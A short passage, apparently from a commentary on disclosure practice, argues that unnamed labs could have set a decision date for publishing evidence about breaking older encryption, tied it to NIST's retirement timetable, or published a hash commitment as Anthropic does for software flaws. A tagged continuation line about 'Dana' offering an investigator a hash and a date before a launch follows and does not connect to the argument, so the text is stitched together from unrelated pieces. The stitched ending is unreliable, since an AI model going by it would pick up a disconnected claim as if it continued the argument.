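The labs gave no date for publishing the evidence. They could reasonably refuse to publish before most of the internet has changed its encryption, and publishing would do some harm even then, because nobody can re-encrypt messages that spies have already recorded. But they could have set a date to decide on publication, or tied that decision to the faster timetable NIST has promised for retiring older encryption. They could also have published a hash commitment, as Anthropic already does for software flaws, with no downside.

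Dana could offer an investigator both a hash and a date, as long as the date falls before the launch.
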